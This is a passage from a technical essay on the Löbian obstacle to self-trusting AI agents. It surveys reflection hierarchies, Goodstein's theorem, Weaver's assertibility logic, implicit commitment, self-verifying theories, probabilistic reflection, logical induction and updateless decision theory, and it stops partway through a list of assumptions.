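Fallenstein and Soares start this ladder at ZFC. An agent that begins seven levels up can rewrite itself seven times, using a weaker theory each time, and the last version can't approve anything like itself. They say this "does not seem particularly satisfactory". The people who build the first agent also have to take the ladder partly on faith, because Fallenstein and Soares prove that all its levels are consistent by assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. ZFC cannot prove this assumption, which is about very large infinite sets.

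Starting at a higher level doesn't remove the problem. The theory T+ω combines all the theories T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on, where ω is the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity, so ω is followed by ω+1, ω+2 and eventually ω+ω and ω×ω. A parent at level ω can approve a child at any finite level, however large, but the level it chooses limits how many generations can follow. A chain that starts at level ω+ω can include two such choices. In general, each child needs a smaller ordinal than its parent, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. Every chain of descendants on this ladder is therefore finite, though there may be no fixed limit on its length when the first agent starts.

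Alan Turing introduced the ladder in 1939, long before anyone applied it to AI, and Solomon Feferman developed it in 1962. Turing hoped to overcome incompleteness by climbing it, and in one sense this works. He proved that every true Π1 sentence is a theorem at level ω+1, if one describes that level in a suitable way. Feferman extended the result to every true sentence of arithmetic by using uniform reflection and higher levels. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) shows that level ωⁿ+1 is enough for every true Π2n+1 sentence.

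An agent cannot prove whatever it needs just by going a bit higher, because Turing's result depends on how the theory's axioms are described. Stating reflection for a theory at an infinite level requires a program that lists its infinitely many axioms, and different programs for the same ordinal can give theories with different theorems. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, explains that Turing's proof builds the truth of the desired sentence into the description of the axioms, so nobody could recognise the description as correct without already knowing that the sentence is true. Turing saw this himself and wrote that his theorem was "as usual" of "no value". The theorem therefore does not help a parent determine whether a child at such a level is trustworthy.

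Alternating between theories fails too. Suppose a parent uses one theory, its child uses another, and the grandchild returns to the first. If each theory proved the next one consistent, the first could chain the proofs and prove its own consistency. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, note that Gödel's theorem excludes any such circle, however long.

If the theories are not indexed by ordinals, there are infinite sequences of consistent theories in which each proves the consistency of the next, and the same is possible for 1-consistency. For 2-consistency, Łełyk and Walsh cite a theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh that no program can list such a sequence. Full reflection implies 2-consistency, so no program can list an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves full reflection for the next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did construct an endless sequence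 with full reflection, but its theories prove falsehoods.

### What is lost at each step

Each child in the chain can prove less than its parent, which is a problem even if a finite chain of a billion generations would be long enough. The following sequences, which Reuben Goodstein described in 1944, give a good example of what a child can no longer prove.

To build a Goodstein sequence, you write a starting number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way, and their exponents too. You then change every 2 into a 3 and subtract 1 to get the next term. You write that term using powers of 3, change every 3 into a 4, subtract 1 again, and so on. For example, 4 is 2², so the next term is 3³ − 1, or 26. In powers of 3 this is 2×3² + 2×3 + 2, so the term after that is 2×4² + 2×4 + 2 − 1, or 41. The next terms are 60, 83 and 109. The sequence grows for an extremely long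 time but eventually reaches 0, after more than 10 to the power 121,000,000 steps. Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0.

His proof replaces the base in each term by ω. The first three terms above become ω^ω, then 2ω² + 2ω + 2, then 2ω² + 2ω + 1. Changing the base doesn't affect these ordinals, and subtracting 1 makes them smaller. Since they can't decrease forever, the sequence must end. Gentzen used essentially the same ordering to prove PA consistent.

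Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. For any particular starting number, PA does prove that the sequence reaches 0. It even proves the statement "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0". But PA lacks the step from "PA proves it" to "it is true". Reflection for PA is that step, so PA+1 proves Goodstein's theorem in a few lines.

Suppose that before answering request n, the warehouse program runs the Goodstein sequence starting at n until it reaches 0. A parent that uses PA+1 can prove that the program answers every request. A child that uses PA can't, so if its rule requires a proof of this general claim, it has to refuse a program that its parent would have accepted. The same problem occurs at higher levels, since PA+2 proves that certain even slower programs always finish and PA+1 does not. Even if an agent wanted its successors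 to be better reasoners, each one would be able to prove less than its parent.

### Would consistency be enough?

The parent's argument requires that whatever the child proves about G be true. If G is a Π1 claim, the parent needs less than this. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives the example "do not destroy the world". If the world is computable, and a computer can check whether the world still exists at time t, then this goal has the form "for every t, the world is intact at time t". If a bounded calculation can also settle whether the child performs b, then b → G is Π1 too. The parent can then derive line 3 from the consistency of the child's theory, because a consistent theory that includes a little arithmetic has no false Π1 theorems.

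This reduces what the parent must assume, but it doesn't help an agent whose child uses the same theory T. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove Con(T), so the parent cannot prove the weaker assumption for the same reason it cannot prove the stronger one. A chain of agents whose theories descend through T + Con(T) and its successors in the ordinal hierarchy is again finite.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) presents the obstacle entirely in terms of consistency. A child with an inconsistent theory could prove that any action meets the goal, so the parent has to prove the child's theory consistent. In its account, the parent can do this only if the child's theorems are a proper subset of its own. This condition is too strict. PA + Con(PA) proves the consistency of PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", even though that theory has theorems that PA + Con(PA)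 lacks. A parent that uses PA + Con(PA) could therefore hand the robot to a child that believes PA is inconsistent. That is safe if the goal is that the robot never enters the aisle, but not if the goal is that it eventually stops.

Assuming consistency instead of soundness does reduce how much an agent gives up at each step. PA + Con(PA) proves more Π1 claims than PA but, like PA, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. In general, if PA + Con(PA) proves that a program finishes on every input, then PA proves this of some program that computes the same function. An agent that goes from PA + Con(PA) to PA therefore gives up much less than one that goes from PA+1 to PA. The case for demanding full soundness is thus weak for goals of the "never" kind, though the parent still needs some assumption about the child that it can't prove about itself.

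### Four ways of failing to trust a proof

Building a successor is one of several situations in which the problem arises. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes four, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In each, a machine reasons in a system S and is allowed to perform an action once it has proved some sentence A. The machine learns something that should be as good as a proof of A, but cannot use it.

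**Naturalistic trust** concerns other reasoners in the machine's environment. The warehouse controller builds an assistant that searches for proofs in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved a new route safe. The controller can conclude that "the route is safe" is provable in S, but not that the route is safe. To conclude that, it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it has already established that the check will succeed.

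**Reflective trust** concerns the machine's own future proofs. The controller finds a short argument that a proof of A exists, perhaps even a procedure that would write the proof out, but the proof is far too long to produce. A calculation that follows the Goodstein sequence from 4 to 0 would be such a proof.

Weaver notes that letting the machine act on a proof of Prov(A), as well as on a proof of A, takes care of both cases. This repair is reasonable if S is sound but terrible if S is only consistent. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" proves its own inconsistency, and therefore proves Prov(A) for every sentence A. With the new rule, a machine using that theory could do anything. Under the old rule its proofs of Π1 claims were still reliable, so the repair removes the one guarantee that consistency provided.

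**Reflectively coherent trust** is about general claims. The controller proves that for every n it can prove request n safe, but it doesn't follow that it can prove all requests safe. Goodstein's theorem is an example of this in PA, and Weaver gives a short argument that no better system avoids the problem. Any S containing PA proves that, for every number g, S proves "g is not a proof of 0 = 1". Either g is not such a proof, and S can confirm this by calculation, or it is one, and then S is inconsistent and proves everything. If S could conclude from this that no g is a proof of 0 = 1, it would have proved its own consistency.

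**Disjunctive trust** arises when the machine proves "A, or A is provable" without proving either half. Weaver credits this version to Cameron Freer. For example, let A be Con(S), the statement that S is consistent. If S is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Con(S). So S can prove "either S is consistent, or S proves that S is consistent". Intuitively, the machine may act if either half is true. But S does not prove the first half if S is consistent, and does not prove the second if S is Σ1-sound.

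Accepting Prov(A) in place of A doesn't resolve the last two cases, because the machine has neither A nor Prov(A). It also can't ignore the word "provable" wherever it appears. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Removing "PA proves" from both halves of this theorem leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. Weaver proposes replacing provability with a notion of warranted assertion that follows different logical rules.

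### How far the difficulty reaches

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not expect this to block the development of AI. The obstacle applies to agents that act only on proofs, and nobody has to build an agent that way. A programmer could also write "approve children that use the same theory" into the parent's rule. The parent would then build the child, and the result would be fine if T is sound. But the parent would not have reached this decision by its ordinary standard of evidence, and the rule would not cover a child whose theory differed slightly.

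Fallenstein and Soares grant that real agents won't reason about the physical world in formal logic. They still think the model is a sensible place to start, because source code is a natural subject for formal proof, and a self-improving system that needed very high confidence in its next version would probably use some. In their research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein compare this with autopilot software, for which people already use formal methods. They would like an agent to be able to conclude, about a successor that reasons as it does: "my own reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound as well". Most people would accept that inference, but in 2014 their list of open technical problems included how an agent could make it without inconsistency. They added that many of the same obstacles carry over to early logics that use probabilities instead of proofs.

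## The case for relying on soundness without proving it

Mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is sound because its axioms seem plainly true of the numbers, and they rely on that belief whenever they use one of its theorems. They don't require a proof of soundness within the theory itself. Several authors think that a machine could trust a theory in the same way, or that anyone who accepts a theory already believes, in effect, that it is sound. Their proposals get around Gödel's and Löb's theorems in different ways, but none derives soundness from a weaker assumption.

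### Assertible instead of true

Weaver tries to solve his four trust problems by giving the machine a new predicate. He writes □A for "A is assertible", meaning that A has a perfect rational justification, and he allows A to contain the box. Under his axioms, "A and B" is assertible exactly when both parts are, "A or B" exactly when at least one part is, and "every number satisfies A" exactly when A(n) is assertible for every n. If A and A → B are assertible, then so is B.

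Weaver adds an axiom scheme called capture, which says A → □A for every A. He argues that a proof must be recognisable as a proof, so anyone who has a proof of A can also show that A has one. He leaves out the converse, □A → A, which he calls release. Accepting release would mean endorsing every proof at once, including proofs that use release, which he suspects is circular. He also uses intuitionistic logic, which does not include the law of excluded middle, "A or not A". The law still holds for sentences of ordinary arithmetic, but not for those containing the box.

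A version of the liar paradox shows why he needs to omit both release and excluded middle. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but capture implies that it is. This refutes L. With release, the refutation would also show that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L, so the system would be inconsistent. With excluded middle, L would be either assertible or not. If L were not assertible, L would hold, but we have just refuted L. If L were assertible, its negation would be assertible too, so a contradiction would be assertible. Without release and excluded middle, the argument ends at "not L" and doesn't reach a contradiction.

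Now take a theory S in the language of arithmetic that contains PA. Weaver extends it to a system S□, which has the axioms of S, induction for formulas with the box, and the axioms for the box. One more axiom, the jump axiom, says that all of these are assertible. S□ can then prove that every theorem of S□ is assertible:

1. The jump axiom covers every axiom except itself.
2. The jump axiom is assertible by capture.
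3. The only rule of inference is a form of modus ponens, and the box axioms ensure that it leads from assertible sentences to assertible sentences.
4. By induction on the length of a proof, every line of every proof is assertible.

Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because the conclusion is "if A is provable, then A is assertible", and without release A cannot be inferred from "A is assertible". S□ also proves that its own consistency is assertible, though it cannot prove that it is consistent.

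Weaver then lets a proof of □A permit any action that a proof of A would permit. If the warehouse controller learns that its assistant has proved a route safe, it can now prove that "the route is safe" is assertible, and send the robot. If it proves that for every n it can prove request n safe, then "request n is safe" is assertible for each n, and so is "all requests are safe". From "A, or A is provable", it can derive □A, which follows in either case. The new rule also avoids the falsehoods that come from deleting "provable", because the box axioms do not allow deriving □(A → B) from □A → □B.

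The rule is only as reliable as the link between being assertible and being true. Weaver proves that if S is sound and A is a false arithmetical sentence, then S□ does not prove A, □A, □□A or A with any more boxes in front. He builds a set of falsehoods in stages, starting with the false arithmetical sentences and adding □A one stage after A. He then checks that the set contains no axiom of S□ and that modus ponens never leads from sentences outside the set to one inside it. The check on axioms fails immediately if S has a false axiom.

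Consistency is not enough here, just as it was not for the simpler rule of acting on a proof that A is provable. Weaver's counterexample is again PA plus "PA is inconsistent". When S is this theory, S□ is consistent but proves that every sentence is assertible.

Even Σ1-soundness is not enough. PA plus "PA is not Σ1-sound" is Σ1-sound, but it proves that some theorem of PA is false. In S□ this theorem is assertible because it is provable, and its negation is assertible by capture, so again every sentence is assertible. With the box, the designers have to assume soundness instead of the machine, and for some goals the assumption is stronger. For example, if the goal is that the robot never enters the aisle, a machine that acts only on a proof of this claim needs only a consistent theory.

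Handing control to a successor is harder, because the parent has to approve all the successor's actions in advance. In Weaver's solution, the parent may act if it proves that the action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, written as κ₁ boxes in front of the goal. The successor needs κ₂ boxes, and so on for each later agent. By axiom, each κ is one more than the next. The parent knows that its successor acts only on proofs that the goal holds with κ₂ boxes. Since theorems are assertible, the parent can add one box, which gives the κ₁ boxes it needs.

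No ordinary numbers satisfy all these axioms, because they would have to decrease forever, but the axioms are consistent because any finite set of them can be satisfied. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and assumes without proof that versions of his two theorems hold for it. His proof of the safety theorem does not carry over as it stands, because it evaluates every numerical term and the κs have no ordinary values.

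### A belief about the logic

A simpler reply to the Löbian obstacle leaves the logic unchanged. The symbols of a theory refer to nothing until someone connects them with numbers, robots and aisles, and "whatever this theory proves is true" is a claim about that connection. On this view, it is unsurprising that the theory can't prove the claim, and no agent needs it to. An agent that acts on its own proofs already assumes the connection holds, so it can assume the same for another agent's proofs. It has no guarantee of this, just as people have no guarantee that the future will resemble the past. If the robot enters the aisle after a proof that it wouldn't, the agent can change its axioms or its view of what they describe.

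Critics ask what an agent does differently when it believes T is sound without proving it. If the belief affects its decisions, the agent is really using a stronger theory, T plus "T is sound". It can then trust a child that uses only T, but not one that shares its belief, so it still cannot trust an agent like itself. If the belief has no effect on its decisions, the agent cannot approve its child, just as it could not without the belief.

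Defenders answer that the child's beliefs don't matter as long as it produces valid proofs in T. They also say that a definition of trust must be wrong if it implies that an agent can't trust itself, and that whether the child will act on its proofs is a separate problem. Critics reply that trusting a successor means giving it control, and that a new definition of trust doesn't make the parent do that.

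The reply does work for an assistant that hands over finished proofs. A designer who believes in T can tell the machine to act on any valid proof in T, whoever found it, and can let it trust a reliable assistant's report that such a proof exists. But if a successor acts by itself, the designer has to write approval of such successors into the parent's rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already considered such a parent, and it is safe if T is sound. Learning from experience cannot replace that assumption. A collision may expose a false axiom about brakes, but if T proves that a program eventually stops when it never does, no observation will reveal the error.

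### Does accepting a theory commit you to its soundness?

Belief in a theory's soundness would not be an extra assumption if accepting the theory already meant accepting its soundness. Philosophers of mathematics call this idea the implicit commitment thesis, which Walter Dean formulated in 2015. It says that anyone who accepts a theory's axioms is committed to further statements that the axioms don't prove. In the strong version, these include uniform reflection. Solomon Feferman held something like this. He wrote in 1962 that a reflection principle expresses "a certain trust" in the axioms, and *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (Nicolai and Piazza, 2018) quotes his later remark that the acceptability of the larger systems is "implicit in acceptance of the starting theory".

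Dean objects that a person can have a coherent reason for accepting a theory and going no further, and he calls such theories "epistemically stable". William Tait argued that primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) captures exactly the finitist part of mathematics, which rests on operations with finite sequences. Adding uniform reflection for PRA gives all of PA, including induction principles that a finitist does not accept. Daniel Isaacson similarly thinks that PA contains the arithmetical truths we can perceive directly from our grasp of the number structure, and that truths beyond it, such as Goodstein's theorem, involve hidden infinitary or higher-order ideas. Uniform reflection for PA is equivalent to a general form of the transfinite induction that Gentzen used to prove PA consistent, so Isaacson has reason to refuse it.

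Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A theory of implicit commitment*, defend the strong version by deriving it from two principles that look much weaker. Under invariance, accepting T brings with it all the commitments of another theory if a simple procedure turns every proof in that theory into a T-proof of the same statement, and elementary arithmetic (EA) can verify that it does. Under axiomatic reflection, accepting T commits one to "every number satisfies A" if EA proves that, for every n, A(n) is one of T's axioms.

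For any formula A, the derivation of uniform reflection goes as follows:

1. For numbers y and n, let R(y, n) be the statement "if y codes a T-proof of A(n), then A(n)".
2. T proves each of these statements. If y codes such a proof, T proves A(n). If it does not, T can confirm this by calculation.
3. EA can verify step 2. So if we add all the statements R(y, n) to T as axioms, we can still convert every proof in the enlarged theory into a T-proof. By invariance, the commitments of the enlarged theory are also commitments of T.
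4. In the enlarged theory every R(y, n) is an axiom, so axiomatic reflection yields "R(y, n) holds for all y and n". This is uniform reflection for A.

Neither principle does this alone, since each has an interpretation that adds nothing to what a theory like PA proves. Łełyk and Nicolai argue that both principles preserve justification, partly because a simple calculation decides whether a sentence is an axiom. They conclude that no theory is epistemically stable, because nobody can accept PA without being able to recognise its axioms. A finitist can avoid this conclusion by accepting each PRA proof individually and never accepting PRA as a whole. Łełyk and Nicolai reply that such a person must explain how to hold a foundational position without access to the axioms that capture it.

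I find the derivation less innocent than its premises suggest.

Together, the two principles turn "EA proves that T proves every instance" into the general claim, and someone who doubts T's soundness will question that inference. The principles also commit anyone who accepts PA plus "PA is inconsistent" to 0 = 1, because that theory proves that 0 = 1 is provable in it. Even a theory whose arithmetical theorems are all true can become inconsistent when one adds uniform reflection for it, and Łełyk and Nicolai mention FS, Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard's theory of truth, as an example. The thesis passes on whatever justification a person has for believing the axioms, so it doesn't help someone who knows only that the axioms are consistent.

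Other philosophers claim less. Łełyk and Nicolai discuss Leon Horsten and Graham Leigh's view that a justified belief in T entitles a person to uniform reflection. An entitlement is a warrant that needs no supporting argument, like our warrant for trusting our eyes. We have one only if we lack sufficient reason to think the principle false and any attempt to justify it would rest on assumptions no more secure than the principle. Brauer (2022) considers only commitment to local reflection, though even this includes the consistency of T.

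Nicolai and Piazza divide the commitment into two parts. Everyone who accepts T accepts a fixed core, which includes the statement that T's axioms are true. Anything further, such as uniform reflection, depends on the person's reasons for accepting T. Their formulation of the core uses a truth predicate but yields no new arithmetical theorems. Finitists can therefore accept it too, but it can't help a parent agent, which needs a new theorem to approve a child that uses T.

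The strong version gives the parent new theorems, but it leads back to the ladder of theories. An agent that adds uniform reflection for T reasons in T+1, and the same thesis commits it to reflection for T+1. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* extends these commitments through the infinite levels, which may give designers a reason to believe in the higher levels, but no level proves its own soundness.

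### Theories that prove their own consistency

The logician Dan Willard found it hard to see how people could motivate themselves to think at all without some presumption of their own consistency. He studied theories with slightly less arithmetic than Gödel's second theorem requires. They take subtraction and division as basic, define addition and multiplication in terms of them, and do not prove that any two numbers have a product. Gödel's argument therefore doesn't apply to them, and Willard can add an axiom that declares the whole theory, including this axiom, to be consistent.

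There is little room to make these theories stronger. According to *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), some theories that prove any two numbers have a sum can also prove their own consistency, but only for semantic tableaux, a restricted form of proof. Others can prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs, but cannot prove that every number has a successor. Results by Pudlák, Solovay, Nelson, Wilkie and Paris show that natural theories that prove every number has a successor cannot prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs.

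In Willard's theories the consistency statement is an axiom, so its proof is one line long and gives no reason to believe it. The reason comes from a separate argument, in ordinary arithmetic, that adding the axiom does not make the theory inconsistent. Adding the corresponding axiom to PA does make it inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem, yet the resulting theory proves its own consistency just as easily. Even where the axiom is true, it rules out only contradictions and does not guarantee that a program stops whenever the theory proves that it stops.

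Artemov keeps PA at full strength but replaces Con(PA) with his series of statements, one for each derivation. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, explains how his procedure, which he calls a selector, finds the PA proofs:

1. Given a derivation D, find a limit n on the complexity of the formulas in it.
2. Write down a definition of truth for formulas up to complexity n. PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences at once, but it can do so for each n.
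3. Prove in PA that every line of D is true by this definition and that 0 = 1 is not. So 0 = 1 does not occur in D.

This does not prove Con(PA), because more complex derivations require ever stronger induction axioms, and no finite part of PA is enough for all of them.

An inconsistent theory would prove all of this too. Artemov answers that his proof is first of all an ordinary mathematical argument, which would fail if PA were inconsistent, and that formalising it in PA only shows that it uses no principles from outside PA. This is useful to someone who already accepts PA's axioms, because they can see that any given derivation is free of contradictions without needing a stronger theory.

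But the method works equally well for a theory with a false axiom. Artemov shows that every theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA proves its own consistency in this way. One such theory is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". It has a verified procedure that takes any derivation and proves that the derivation does not end in a contradiction, but it also proves that some derivation does. Artemov writes that the value of such a proof depends on how much we trust the theory.

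The method also has an upper limit. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA cannot use it to prove the consistency of PA + Con(PA). PA can use it for some theories a little stronger than itself. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) gives a series of examples, which add to PA repeated versions of "slow consistency", a weaker statement than Con(PA).

Artemov thinks his result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI, and he calls PA a "self-certified verification engine" for Π1 claims. But the parent agent still has a problem, because it needs one general theorem that covers every proof its child might find. Artemov stresses that selector proofs add no theorems to PA, so a parent that acts only on theorems can do nothing new with them. Its designers could let it treat a selector proof as a proof of the corresponding general claim. But under that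 rule, a machine that used PA plus "PA is inconsistent" would accept both Con(PA) and its negation, so the designers would first need some other reason to believe the machine's axioms are true.

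## The case for calibrated probabilities in place of soundness

An agent that has to prove that everything its successor proves is true cannot do so because of Löb's theorem. Some researchers think the agent doesn't need this proof, and that it only needs the kind of confidence in its own or another agent's conclusions that people have in a weather forecaster. A forecaster is reliable if it rains on about 90% of the days to which she gave a 90% chance of rain, even though some of her forecasts are wrong. Demski credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities.

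To use this idea, an agent must assign probabilities to mathematical claims, including some about its own probabilities. Self-reference caused the trouble in logic, so the first task was to show that it causes less trouble with probabilities.

### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence meaning "this sentence is not true", and would contradict itself. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2013) replaces truth with probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

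Let P give every sentence a probability. P must be coherent, meaning that it obeys the usual laws of probability and gives 1 to every theorem of some chosen theory. The language has a symbol for P, so sentences can describe P's own values. The probabilistic reflection principle is that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So P is certain of its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. The sentence L, "P gives L a probability below 1/2", shows why. If P(L) were below 1/2, P would be certain of that, and so certain of L. If P(L) were above 1/2, P would be certain of that too, and would give L probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(L) must be exactly 1/2. P is then certain that P(L) lies within any range around 1/2, however narrow, but is uncertain whether it is below 1/2. If the principle also held for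 ranges that include their endpoints, P would be certain that P(L) is at least 1/2 and would give L probability 0, which would bring back the paradox.

The principle is stated in only one direction, but it implies a converse for ranges that include their endpoints: if P gives any positive probability to "P(φ) is from a to b", then P(φ) really is from a to b.

The existence proof maps each coherent distribution P to the set of coherent distributions that assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b". A fixed-point theorem then shows that some P belongs to its own set. The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledged that this proves such a P exists without showing how to compute it.

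Whether P can be right about the ordinary numbers depends on the sentence. If the chosen theory is true, P can be right about all the arithmetic that theory proves. It cannot be right about everything that involves its own symbol, as the sentence G, "P gives G a probability below 1", shows:

1. Suppose P(G) is below 1. Then some fraction b lies between P(G) and 1, and P is certain that P(G) is below b. So P is certain of G, and P(G) is 1 after all.
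2. Therefore P(G) is 1, which means P is certain that P(G) is below 1.
3. By the reflection principle, P is also certain that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on.

P therefore assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is less than 1 − 1/n for some whole number n, but probability 0 to the claim for each particular n. This makes P ω-inconsistent, like PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", so all of P's probability is on structures with nonstandard numbers.

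Repeating step 1 inside P's own reasoning shows that P must give probability 0 to the statement that P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle. Although each instance of the principle holds, P cannot endorse the general rule, which a parent agent would need to approve a child. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* proposes stating such principles with a separate truth predicate for quoting and unquoting.

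### A market in mathematical claims

A machine cannot use a P that it cannot compute. Coherence is also too much to ask of a limited reasoner. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the same axioms as 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner must be equally sure of both without calculating anything.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, described an algorithm that does without perfect coherence and revises its probabilities every day. They define its standard of good reasoning in terms of a market:

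- A deductive process releases theorems over time. For example, on day n it might have released every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
- The market sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true, and the price is the reasoner's probability.
- Traders are programs that submit orders each day. They may look at the prices, but the size of an order must change continuously with them, and a trader's computing time on day n can grow only as a polynomial in n.
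- To value a trader's holdings on day n, consider every way of calling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems released so far. Each is a "world", and the holdings have a value in each world.

A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and worlds, never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears, the trader can lose only what it has spent. From then on it gains 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

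Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm gives each trader a budget, combines the traders into one large trader, and uses a fixed-point theorem to find prices at which that trader cannot profit. Such prices exist because traders' orders vary continuously with prices. If traders could buy the sentence "my price today is below 80 cents" whenever its price was below 80 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would be stable. With continuous orders, the inductor learns to price such sentences so close to 80 cents that traders can't detect which side the price is on.

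Many good properties follow from this criterion. If a program can quickly write out a list of theorems, the inductor's probability for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if the proofs are far too long to have appeared by then. If no efficient program can predict certain distant digits of π, the inductor learns to give each a 10% chance of being a 7.

However, the properties hold only in the long run, and there is no computable bound on how long that is. An algorithm can even set all its probabilities to zero on day 23 and still be a logical inductor. An engineer who consults a logical inductor on a particular day therefore has no guarantee about that day's answer. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" and intend it as a theoretical model.

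### Trust in later beliefs

The property closest to a reflection principle is the self-trust theorem. Roughly, for any probability p:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

If an inductor currently assigns φ a low probability but learns that it will later assign φ more than 95%, it should now assign φ at least 95%, even without learning why the probability will rise. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) summarise this as inductors having "strong trust in their own reasoning process".

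The exact theorem concerns a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂ and so on, which a program can write quickly, and a later day f(n) for each n. The error disappears as n grows. The theorem replaces the sharp condition "P_later(φ) > p" with a weight that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the later probability passes p, because it would be false otherwise. For example, let φ be "on the later day, the inductor's probability for this sentence will be below 50%". Given that the later probability is at least 50%, φ is false, so the inductor should give it a probability near 0. But given only that the later probability is extremely close to 50%, the inductor assigns φ roughly 50%.

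This avoids the difficulty that stopped the parent agent, because an inductor can give its later self's conclusions about as much weight as that later self will give them. However, the inductor is only trusting a later version of the same market, given the same theorems.

### An inductor over a false theory

Suppose those theorems come from the theory T, which is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". The existence theorem covers every theory whose axioms a program can list, including T. The properties above require the theory to be consistent, and T is consistent if PA is.

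T proves that Search halts, where Search is the program that looks for a contradiction in PA. The inductor's probability for "Search halts" therefore goes to 1, although Search runs forever. A trader who knows that Search runs forever can never show a profit by selling shares in the claim at 99 cents. Trades are valued only in worlds consistent with the released theorems, which include T's false axiom. Search halts in all of those worlds, so the trader owes a dollar on each share sold and loses a cent.

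Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probability for a sentence goes to 1 in the long run if and only if the theory proves the sentence. The inductor's certainties are therefore only as reliable as the theory.

| Claim | True? | Long-run probability, inductor over PA | Long-run probability, inductor over T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search halts | No | Strictly between 0 and 1 | 1 |
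| Search never halts | Yes | Strictly between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Search halts within a million steps | No | 0 | 0 |
| The warehouse program never fails, when in fact it does | No | 0 | 0 |

The table assumes that PA is sound. Its last two rows show that consistency is enough to keep either inductor from believing a false bounded or Π1 claim forever. Deadlines help here, as they did with proofs. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, both inductors learn to give almost no probability on day n to "Search halts within f(n) steps". If the warehouse program runs Search before it shuts down, the inductor over T becomes certain that the program will eventually stop, but not that it will stop by any specific time.

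Calibration does not reveal the error, because in the calibration theorem a claim counts as correct if the theory proves it. For example, T proves every claim of the form "Search halts at some step after step n", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These claims are all false, but the inductor over T learns to give them probabilities near 1 and gets a perfect score.

A defender could reply that designers shouldn't give an inductor a dubious axiom as a certainty. They can start from a weak theory and leave stronger axioms uncertain, since an inductor keeps a positive probability for any consistent set of additional axioms that a program can list. This is an advantage of probabilities, because with a prover designers have to either accept or reject an axiom they doubt.

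But the criterion barely constrains the probability. An inductor over PA converges to some probability for "PA is consistent", but Garrabrant and colleagues note that it need not be high. Observing longer runs of Search doesn't bring that probability to 1 either. For any computable method whose probabilities are coherent in the limit, there are general claims whose probability doesn't approach 1 as the method observes more examples. And conditioning the inductor over PA on "PA is inconsistent" gives the probabilities of a logical inductor over T.

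### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

An agent needs a decision theory as well as probabilities to decide whether to build or become a different agent. Under many decision theories, the agent should replace the theory it uses with a different one.

Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, so it refuses if it updates on what it has seen. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so the agent would like to rewrite itself into one that pays. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive by choosing the response the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

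Demski, with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, studied when such an agent has no reason to modify itself. If it chooses its whole policy in one calculation, the result is easy, but no realistic agent can work out every future response at once. Their main theorem therefore concerns the earlier version, UDT 1.0, which chooses each response separately. Suppose the warehouse controller, in a quiet moment, can solder in the rule "brake if a box falls". The theorem says that it does not strictly prefer any such change, given five assumptions:

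- Each modification fixes one response to one other situation, and cannot force further modifications.
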